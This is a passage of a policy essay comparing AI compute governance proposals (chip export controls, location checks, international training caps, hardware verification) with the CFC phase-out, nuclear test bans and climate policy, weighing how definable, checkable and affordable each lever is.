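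Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible on a large scale. The CSET results cast doubt on this, at least for occasional checks. The article's stronger objection is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in a Singapore server may be working for an American company or for a middleman with links to China. Location checks therefore do nothing about remote access, and they cannot show whether a chip is training a frontier model or recommending products.

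Scientists could detect CFCs in the open air, but a chip in a warehouse in Shenzhen releases nothing that identifies it.

Congress is considering a requirement for such checks, along with two other measures:

| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips would need a location check or another safeguard against diversion | House committee approved a version in March; negotiators are working on including it in the annual defence bill |
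| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months | Not yet passed, but McGuire expects it to pass by the end of the year |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, including a ban on selling China any of ASML's immersion lithography machines | Not yet passed, but McGuire expects it to pass by the end of the year |

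The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department decide how to verify chip locations, and the department could choose only "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that these need not be unannounced, so an owner might have time to move chips back before a visit. Rehman has no legal training, but the worry is sensible for any inspection. The committee version gives the department a year to introduce basic safeguards, up from 180 days in an earlier draft, and requirements for better safeguards could take about four years. Nvidia has been reluctant to support the bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

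### Do the controls slow China down?

The controls have probably left China with far fewer chips than it would have bought without them. In Epoch AI's figures, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the world total. This excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

Chinese manufacturers could not fill the gap. In 2024 Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, reportedly produced about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, compared with the million that Nvidia delivered legally. Even this output depended partly on foreign factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that in 2024 and 2025 Huawei relied on a stockpile of TSMC-made *dies*, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits. McGuire argues that the United States should keep the controls because Huawei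 can't catch up with Nvidia.

The effect of export controls on Chinese models is much harder to see. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If only computing power mattered, and the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a country with a tenth of the computing power would be about a year and a half behind.

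This comparison is crude, because a national total doesn't determine how much computing power one developer can use for one model. But it suggests that Chinese developers have made up for much of the shortage, perhaps by improving their algorithms, learning from the outputs of American models, renting chips abroad or using smuggled ones. The shortage may also have effects that benchmarks do not measure, such as limiting how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. They might be level with American ones, or ahead.

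Critics say the controls help China's chip industry by giving it customers. A Chinese developer that would rather buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its chips. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to have enough capacity to replace Huawei's stockpile of dies from TSMC. It estimated that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of the roughly 45,000 wafers that SMIC can process each month on its most advanced production lines.

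When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Tang and Tran (2026) find in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the decision to sell H200s helps Chinese developers in the short term but does not seem to have altered China's effort to make its own chips. The controls may well have strengthened that effort at first, but the Chinese government now appears determined to continue it whatever the United States does. Relaxing the controls would therefore give China more computing power without making it much more dependent on Nvidia.

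Limits on CFCs encouraged less harmful substitutes, but limits on Nvidia's chips encourage Huawei to develop chips that can train the same models, and the better those chips are, the less the control achieves. The MATCH Act tries to address this by cutting off Chinese chipmakers' access to the machines they need. This has a better chance of working than it would in most industries because so few companies make the machines.

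### Holding back a rival and reducing a hazard

American officials describe the controls mainly as a way to stay ahead of China. The November rule, as Johnson quotes it, is meant to hinder companies from "countries of concern" that want to train advanced models. BIS (2026) presents it as part of an effort to promote American technology worldwide while protecting national security. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule will help protect "America’s lead in the AI race".

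The controls do not limit what American developers can train, and the January 2026 rule gives American customers priority for chips. A comparable CFC policy would have banned American sales to the Soviet Union but left production for domestic use unlimited. The controls also may not reduce the total amount of computing. As long as demand exceeds what TSMC can make, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China will probably end up in a data center somewhere else.

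Export controls could still make AI somewhat safer. A country with a long lead could use some of it for testing, but the controls don't require its companies to do so, and three months is not a long lead. Fewer frontier developers would also mean fewer organizations that could lose control of a model. The best safety argument for the controls is that the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so delaying them also delays when anyone can download a model with a given dangerous skill. But this only postpones the danger, and American companies will usually have built a model with that skill already.

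The controls may also make it harder to agree on limits that apply to everyone. Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that any American proposal to restrict computing is another attempt to keep China behind. And if Huawei replaces Nvidia in China, inspectors under a future treaty would have to trace chips through Chinese factories instead of through one American company's sales records.

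## Proposals for an international cap on AI training

A *training cap* would prohibit every training run above a set amount of compute. It would apply even to American companies, which export controls leave free to train models of any size. It is the AI policy most like the CFC phase-out, because developers could not make a larger run legal by filing a report or a safety plan. The draft proposals so far come from researchers and campaigners rather than governments.

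### The drafts

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a short treaty text that would ban the civilian and military development, use and possession of AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Taken literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already in use and had taken about 20 times that much computation. The text leaves the rules for inspections to later negotiations.

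Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a much more detailed agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could wipe out humanity. Their cap is also 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. A joint technical body could grant exceptions even above the cap, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

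*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits on chip production, a global register of chips, and chips that stop working after a set number of operations. Experts could lower the cap on training whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its limits would cover running models as well as training them.

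| Draft | Cap | What stays legal | Who checks | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ FLOP | Smaller systems, with safety rules from 10²¹ | Countries report their own chips; an agency would follow | No trade measures |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Existing models, smaller runs, approved exceptions | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | No chips or chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and possibly force |
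| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Adjustable, with 10²⁵ as an example | Runs below the cap | Audits of supply chains and computing records | Export controls on chips |
| Aguirre | Open to negotiation | Computing below the limit | A new agency that receives reports directly from the chips | No high-end chips |

The unit used for a cap also needs a careful definition. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that its training run used hardly any FLOPs. Scher and colleagues avoid this loophole by counting operations in every format.

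### A very low limit

Scher and colleagues propose capping training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. They report that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded this cap by mid-2025. One was DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms will have improved by the time any treaty takes effect.

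Governments have accepted limits below existing levels before, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the major powers to scrap dozens of warships. But the Montreal Protocol began with a freeze and a 20% cut, whereas this cap would reduce the largest training runs by 99.8%. Scher and colleagues suggest phasing it in, beginning with measures to build trust and share information.

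The proposals go much further than the Montreal Protocol in dealing with countries that refuse. If sanctions failed, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. The stated reason is that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, while the ozone layer could survive a few holdouts. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in an estimated six months or so. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

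Members would promise not to retaliate against such attacks. A nuclear-armed country seems very unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory, so the threat would work mainly against weaker countries.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot check how anyone uses chips until they know where the chips are. Under the Scher draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

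The limit of 16 chips follows from the cap. An H100 running at half its top speed on 8-bit numbers does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Larger clusters are easier to find but also much faster. The table combines the authors' judgements about detection with the same assumed speed, ignoring the time that big clusters lose to communication:

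| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Poor | 4 months | 32 years |

Intelligence agencies could police a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP fairly well, because breaking it within a few months would require a site that is hard to hide. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is safer if inspectors can enforce it, but they might well miss a cluster large enough to break it. American negotiators faced a similar choice in 1960, when they proposed to ban only the underground nuclear tests they thought they could detect.

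New chips are easier to track than old ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the few factories that make advanced processors and their specialized memory until it is installed in a declared facility. Members could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, which would be the nearest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's production limits.

The existing stock of chips is a bigger problem, particularly in China, because Epoch AI's high estimate of the computing power smuggled there is more than five times its low estimate. If China declared an amount in the middle of that range, American officials could not tell from their own records whether the declaration was complete.

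Under the draft, countries could ask for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country, about as many as the United States wanted in the Soviet Union in 1961. But every inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block one on its own soil. The draft relies on spying and informants to make up for this. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that stopped employees from reporting violations, and offer asylum to those employees and their families.

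### Seeing what the chips do

Declared data centers would still contain enough chips for illegal training. They could lawfully run existing models for millions of users, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training.

With 2025 methods, training an AI model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does. Inspectors could require slow cables, which would let operators run models but make large training runs impractical. They could also measure a building's power use and network traffic, ask the operator what each group of chips was doing, and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If nobody could tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

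Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to practical use. Some appear at more than one level because simple versions exist and stronger ones do not:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use or working in prototype | Site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, export controls |
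| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, a chip register, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of training, built-in off-switches |
| Only an idea | Training that cannot start until several governments have each entered a digital key |

A treaty would rely most on the methods that are furthest from ready. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, for example, but the company designed the counters to find faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance of operations and disable part of the chip when the allowance ran out. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

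In a *proof of training*, a developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of training and check that it led from one copy to the next. This would reveal a false account of a declared run, but not an undeclared run.

Ansari cites an estimate that counters and similar devices would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and colleagues hope to shorten the second stage to a year or two by adding devices to existing chips. Either way, the first inspectors would have to work inside the data centers, as two resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at each American nuclear power plant.

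Software can help inspectors by recognizing AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Programs have done this with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise the training. Ansari argues that special hardware need not be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. A government laboratory could alter a few chips, but hardly thousands. A flaw secretly built in at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect a whole production run.

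Inspection would also expose secrets. Under the Scher draft, officials could examine the code and data of every run above 10²² FLOP, though they could not take copies away. Military and intelligence data centers would get less intrusive checks, so each side would have reason to suspect the other of hiding forbidden training there.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could try to avoid inspectors by dividing a run among clusters too small to declare. At the speed assumed above, about 117 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and they would fit into eight clusters of no more than 16 chips each. The Scher draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, so splitting a run this way would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to detect it.

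Slow connections between sites would leave the chips idle some of the time. But Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The computers training one such model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic to detect.

Small violations would therefore be much easier than large ones. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 100 days would take about 11,700 H100s at more than 700 sites, and someone would have to buy, power and maintain them all without being noticed. Milton Mueller, whom Ansari treats as the strongest sceptic, thinks control is unrealistic because AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing. This is an overstatement while the best models still need tens of thousands of specialized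 chips, but it would become more accurate if they needed only a few hundred.

### Would a cap slow better algorithms?

Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability, but researchers also need chips to develop those algorithms. A cap might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that would make it less effective.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea on 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the *transformer*, the design that most language models use, took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, mostly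 because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and did not require training a whole model.

Barnett then estimated that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and about half if no researcher had been allowed more than eight H100s. He concludes that a cap alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. This may be one reason Chinese models have stayed so close to American ones.

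The true figures could be higher, because published papers leave out failed experiments and often the expensive work of proving that a method works at full scale. Barnett also had no access to the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the total compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow research somewhat. But Barnett adds up the compute for all the experiments in a paper, while the treaty drafts limit each training run separately. A team could train 20 models with 10²³ FLOP each, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, without breaking a cap of 10²⁴.

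If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a model trained at the cap would match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models after a little over four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to do more than delay such models.

### Restricting research

Miotti and Wasil would review the cap every year. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, including work on better training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient AI chips. Members of their proposed agreement could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research.

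They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no alternative. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Enforcement would eventually require monitoring home computers, which they consider wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different kind of AI might hardly need special chips.

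To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The authors think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them might have a useful idea. The authors cite precedents such as American laws that made nuclear weapons research secret from the moment someone did it. Nuclear weapons also require uranium or plutonium, however, while a new training method may need only a few people and ordinary computers.

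The draft's restrictions on research make the policy lever much less bounded. Honest inspectors can agree on whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could easily disagree about whether a paper on drug discovery also advances "general cognitive capabilities", the draft's criterion for restricting research. The Montreal Protocol limited a few products and gave chemists a reason to invent others, without having to restrict chemistry itself.

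Without such restrictions, the cap would be simpler but would become ineffective sooner. It could still be worth having for a few years, especially if governments used the time to develop better ways of checking chips.

The plan has another weakness that research bans do not fix. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially, so governments could let people keep using them. METR's tests show that models can now complete much longer tasks. If they can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training.

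### What would people use instead?

Refrigerators could still be made and used after the CFC phase-out because CFCs had substitutes. Scher and colleagues offer two partial substitutes for new frontier models. The first is existing models, which people could keep using and improve a little. With 10²³ FLOP, a model with 400 billion parameters could be trained on about 42 billion more tokens, or 0.3% of the 15 trillion in the earlier example. The second is specialized AI for uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics, which their draft would permit and encourage.

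A cap would be less disruptive at first than many people might expect, because people could keep using existing models. The loss would be the improvements that never arrived. It would grow every year, and companies and investors that had counted on better models would feel it immediately. The plan's proponents accept that it would give up some of AI's benefits, hurt industry and financial markets, and end America's lead. They think a substantial risk of extinction outweighs all of this, so someone who considers that risk tiny has little reason to support the plan.

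Specialized systems are a weaker substitute for frontier models. A program that reads X-rays cannot write software or draft a contract, and people value frontier models largely because one model can do so many things. Supporters of a cap are worried partly by that same breadth. A substitute that did everything a frontier model does would probably carry many of the same dangers, whereas the coolants that replaced CFCs did the same job without destroying ozone.

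Other critics doubt that small models are safe enough. Ansari cites Puri's findings that models far below today's thresholds can pose significant risks, and that limits low enough to cover them would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

The AI equivalent of a new coolant would be a reliable way to make powerful general models safe. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of success at this, which they warn could take decades. A cap would give companies a strong reason to pay for such research, just as the expected CFC cuts gave DuPont a reason to develop substitutes. But DuPont already had a promising chemical and knew how to test it. Without an exception, AI companies would have to show that their methods worked on models more powerful than any they could legally train.

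### Halting data-center construction

A government could stop companies from building data centers without waiting for a treaty, and inspectors could easily check compliance. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data center construction in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI.

A halt on data center construction would be a poor substitute for a training cap. Companies could go on training with the chips they have, replace those chips with faster ones in the same buildings, or build new data centers in other countries. The halt would also block data centers meant only to run existing models. It would mainly limit how much larger the biggest training runs could become, and only in the country that adopted it.

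### What the United States and China have agreed

Any serious cap depends on the United States and China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Xi Jinping told Trump that they could also work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

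They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

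The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) did not find this in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work.

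Negotiators would still have to settle which military actions are "major" and whether a person who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. Satellites could not check either point. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and nothing either side has announced would limit the compute a developer may use for training. A training cap would require American labs to give up their technological lead, which Bessent said in the same interview they needed to keep as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

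## How the AI levers compare with ozone, test bans and climate

American reluctance to give up a technological lead would obstruct almost any training cap, however well its authors designed it. Whether a cap or another AI policy has the makings of a bounded lever is a separate question. The five tests allow a direct comparison with the older cases:

| Case | Definable | Checkable | Concentrated | Affordable to give up | Lastingly tied to the harm |
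|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC phase-out | Yes: named chemicals | Mostly: supply records, later air samples | Yes: few producers | Yes, once substitutes arrived | Yes: steady damage per kilogram |
| Nuclear test bans | Yes: place of the explosion, or its yield | Yes in the open air, roughly for yield | Yes: two or three governments at first | Yes: testing continued underground | To fallout yes, to the arms race no |
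| Climate policy | Yes for fossil carbon, less so for net emissions | Mostly: fuel records | No: users everywhere | No: most sectors need the energy | Yes: fixed carbon dioxide per tonne of carbon |
| Compute thresholds | Mostly: disputes over reused models | Only with the developer's records | Yes: few developers | Yes: developers give up nothing | Loosely, and less each year |
| Licensing | Who must apply, yes; "safe enough", no | Security yes, a model's safety no | Yes: few developers | Depends on how often the authority refuses | Closely, if tests could predict behaviour |
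| Chip export controls | Yes for speed, less so for ownership | At export yes, afterwards poorly | Yes: very few suppliers | Mostly: sellers have other customers | Loosely: chips do many kinds of work |
| Training cap | Yes for training, no for banned research | Large sites yes, small ones no | Yes, for now | No: only partial substitutes | For a few years, unless governments lower it |

### Cost and the link to harm

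All four AI policies do well on concentration. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten companies, far fewer parties than climate policy has to reach. The policies do less well on the criteria in the last two columns.

Compute thresholds score well on cost only because they let developers keep training whatever they like, so the score doesn't show that anyone could afford a real limit. Export controls cost Americans little because people in other countries go without the chips. The training cap fails on cost, and it is the only one of the four levers that would certainly make every frontier developer give something up.

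The 1963 test ban suggests one way around this problem, because it left governments free to test underground. A similar AI policy would remove most of the danger while leaving developers another way to get what they want, but nobody has found one.

Training compute is also less closely linked to harm than fossil carbon is. A fixed limit on fossil carbon would keep working if clean energy became cheap enough, but even an affordable cap on training compute would need regular adjustment as algorithms improved.

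Licensing could eventually do best on this test if researchers learned to predict what a model will do, because an authority would then judge the danger itself instead of a proxy.

### The money at stake

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on AI data centers and the equipment and energy for them. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes the figure from a Bloomberg count. Alphabet committed over $1 trillion and Meta over $800 billion. These commitments are separate from what large technology companies had already spent on AI infrastructure, which *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put at over $1 trillion in July.

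EPA estimated that CFC controls would cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars, or about $65 billion today. The technology companies' commitments are more than 40 times as large. According to Sunstein, the controls cost less than EPA expected because industry found better methods.

But the two figures measure different things. EPA estimated what Americans would lose by replacing CFCs, whereas the $3 trillion is the price of things that companies expect to use. A training cap would not make a data center worthless, because its owner could still run existing models there. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for future leases, some of which last 30 years, and some of the rest is unrelated to data centers. The closest equivalent for CFCs would be the value of the chemical plants that made them and all the equipment that used them.

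The $3 trillion also excludes what people would have gained from better models, which could be a larger cost. If a cap eliminated a tenth of the commitments, the loss would be about $300 billion, more than four times EPA's figure in today's money, before counting any of those gains. EPA also estimated benefits 170 times as large as the costs. Nobody has a comparably firm estimate of the benefits of a training cap, because they depend mostly on how likely a catastrophe is.

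The commitments still matter politically. They have pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning more cash leaves the business than comes in, so both companies badly need their AI revenue to grow. DuPont could expect to profit from replacing CFCs, but these companies would have no obvious new product to sell under a cap.

Some of this spending may not be worth defending. Stanciuc cites the research firm Gartner's warning that much of it may never pay off. Local opposition has also halted or delayed about $156 billion of possible data-center investment in the United States, according to a 2026 essay in Resources, an environmental economics magazine. Many communities apparently think they can do without a data center, though they may only want it built somewhere else.

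### Arguments for a narrow lever

Baxter's *The Architecture of the Threshold* likens the supply chain for AI chips to CFC production in the 1980s. Because the chips come from few places, a treaty could use them to enforce a ceiling on training runs. Baxter's best argument is that such a ceiling would apply to everyone. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so even a cautious one has little reason to do it.

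Baxter concedes that countries could hide clusters or refuse to join. A more basic weakness in the comparison is that a chip may be used only for harmless tasks, such as recommending films. Most CFCs eventually leaked into the air, so limiting their production also limited the damage. Governments that want to stop dangerous training without stopping everything else have to control how people use chips, which was rarely necessary for CFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

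One draft treaty moves the control further up the supply chain. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, would normally let member countries buy AI chips but would control the machines that make them more strictly. A chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built its own chip factories and then left the treaty could keep making chips for much longer.

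Aaron Scher, who helped write the proposal for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, also cites the CFC ban as a precedent. But in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cautions that such precedents don't make a treaty against superintelligence normal or guarantee that it would work.

Concentrated supply was only part of why the ozone treaty worked. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) partly credits the treaty's clearly defined scope, which diplomats could copy by dealing only with advanced AI. Other conditions are harder to copy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists scientific agreement about the risk, identifiable alternatives and financial help for countries that would otherwise lose out. On scientific agreement, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts the present disagreement about AI risks with the world's united response to the bombing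 of Hiroshima.

Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team at the Arcadia Impact AI Safety Governance Taskforce, would regulate capability instead of compute. Developers would have to meet legally binding limits on particular tests before releasing a model. This would avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds, because a small model with a dangerous ability would face the same limits as a large one. Schwab thinks the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators.

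Those indicators were much simpler than a test of an AI model. CFC-12 can be weighed consistently, but a model's score can change with the wording of the questions or a little further training. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) add in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that high scores on such tests are often a poor guide to how a model performs at real work. Schwab accepts that the speed of AI development makes it hard to set good benchmarks. Like a release licence, the limit would also miss models that a company uses only internally.

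Schwab's other proposal is to penalize countries that leave an AI treaty, for example by denying them access to markets. Schwab thinks the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change failed partly because countries could leave without penalty. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the American withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

A treaty that is hard to leave might also discourage governments from joining. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that they will want a way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits could change quickly. He suggests a four-month notice period, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. That would give the remaining members some time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

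Finke also asks when the limits should end, a question that hardly arose for CFCs. Few people wanted CFCs back once good substitutes existed, but most people who propose a training cap hope to lift it one day. None of the treaties Finke examined, including the Montreal Protocol and several arms agreements, set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. He proposes a fixed term for the cap and an organization to decide what developers must show before the limit rises.

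### Arguments that AI is more like climate change

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 post by Steve Newman on the blog Second Thoughts, compares AI risk with climate change. AI capability has several sources, including larger budgets, better training methods, new model designs and custom chips, so it can still grow if only one of them is limited. Because most harms increase gradually, a ban on models with more than a trillion parameters would be as arbitrary as a target of 2 °C of warming. Newman expected AI policy, like climate policy, to become a patchwork of whatever measures were politically possible.

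The number of sources matters less for AI than for climate. Greenhouse gases come from an enormous number of engines, boilers and farms with different owners, whereas the budgets, methods, designs and chips that Newman lists are concentrated in a few companies. A regulator that supervised those companies could deal with all four at once. Newman also makes an exception for loss of control, which might begin at a definite level of capability, though nobody knows which.

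Newman thought AI safety would cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace the world's energy system. But the estimate leaves out the opportunities lost by developing AI more slowly, which make up most of the cost of a training cap.

*Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blogger's reply (act65, 2025), argues that the timing is different for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Overfishing and climate change become easier to deal with once the damage is obvious, because countries can then see that cooperation is worth it. With AGI, the reward for developing it first stays very large, and the damage may appear too late. Smaller accidents might still provide a warning, but if they don't, a patchwork that improves over several decades would be a poor plan.

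In a paper that first appeared in June 2025, Wang and colleagues make a different case against a narrow lever. They call general-purpose AI a poor target for regulation because the same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and check computer code, which have different dangers and often fall under different laws. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, and a rule based on those will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

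AI developers could respond to a compute threshold the way seed companies responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules applied to a particular technique, recombinant DNA, so the companies switched to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, which the rules did not cover in the same way. The resulting crops may be just as risky, or more so.

Wang and colleagues provide the best reply to their own argument. They accept technical limits as a last resort if rules on particular uses would be impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Bioweapons and loss of control might qualify, since a court case after a pandemic would come too late. Their argument is therefore much stronger against using compute to regulate hiring software than against using it to prevent a catastrophe.

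A proposal based on carbon markets combines the two comparisons. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website that gives only Christoph's views, suggests that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-risk training runs and issue tradable permits. A developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a careful company might need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a careless one permits for 2 × 10²⁶.

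This would reward safety work directly, and cloud companies already measure and bill for computing. Christoph points out that the EU's carbon market also started badly, with too many permits and a price crash, but that the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. Other policies and cheaper renewable energy must account for some of the drop.

Christoph warns that "Compute is not harm" and that developers might split up their work to avoid the rules. Permits are also harder to trade safely for compute than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. But if ten AI developers each have permits for 10²⁵ FLOP and one buys all the others' permits, it can train a model with ten times as much compute as any of them could before, although the total hasn't changed. The regulator could charge more for dangerous runs, but it would then have to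 measure the danger, which licensing authorities cannot yet do. It could also limit the compute used in each run, which would amount to a training cap.

### Resilience instead of restrictions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both comparisons as a basis for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that governments should deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), was sympathetic to their economic argument but thought AI dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from releasing some products.

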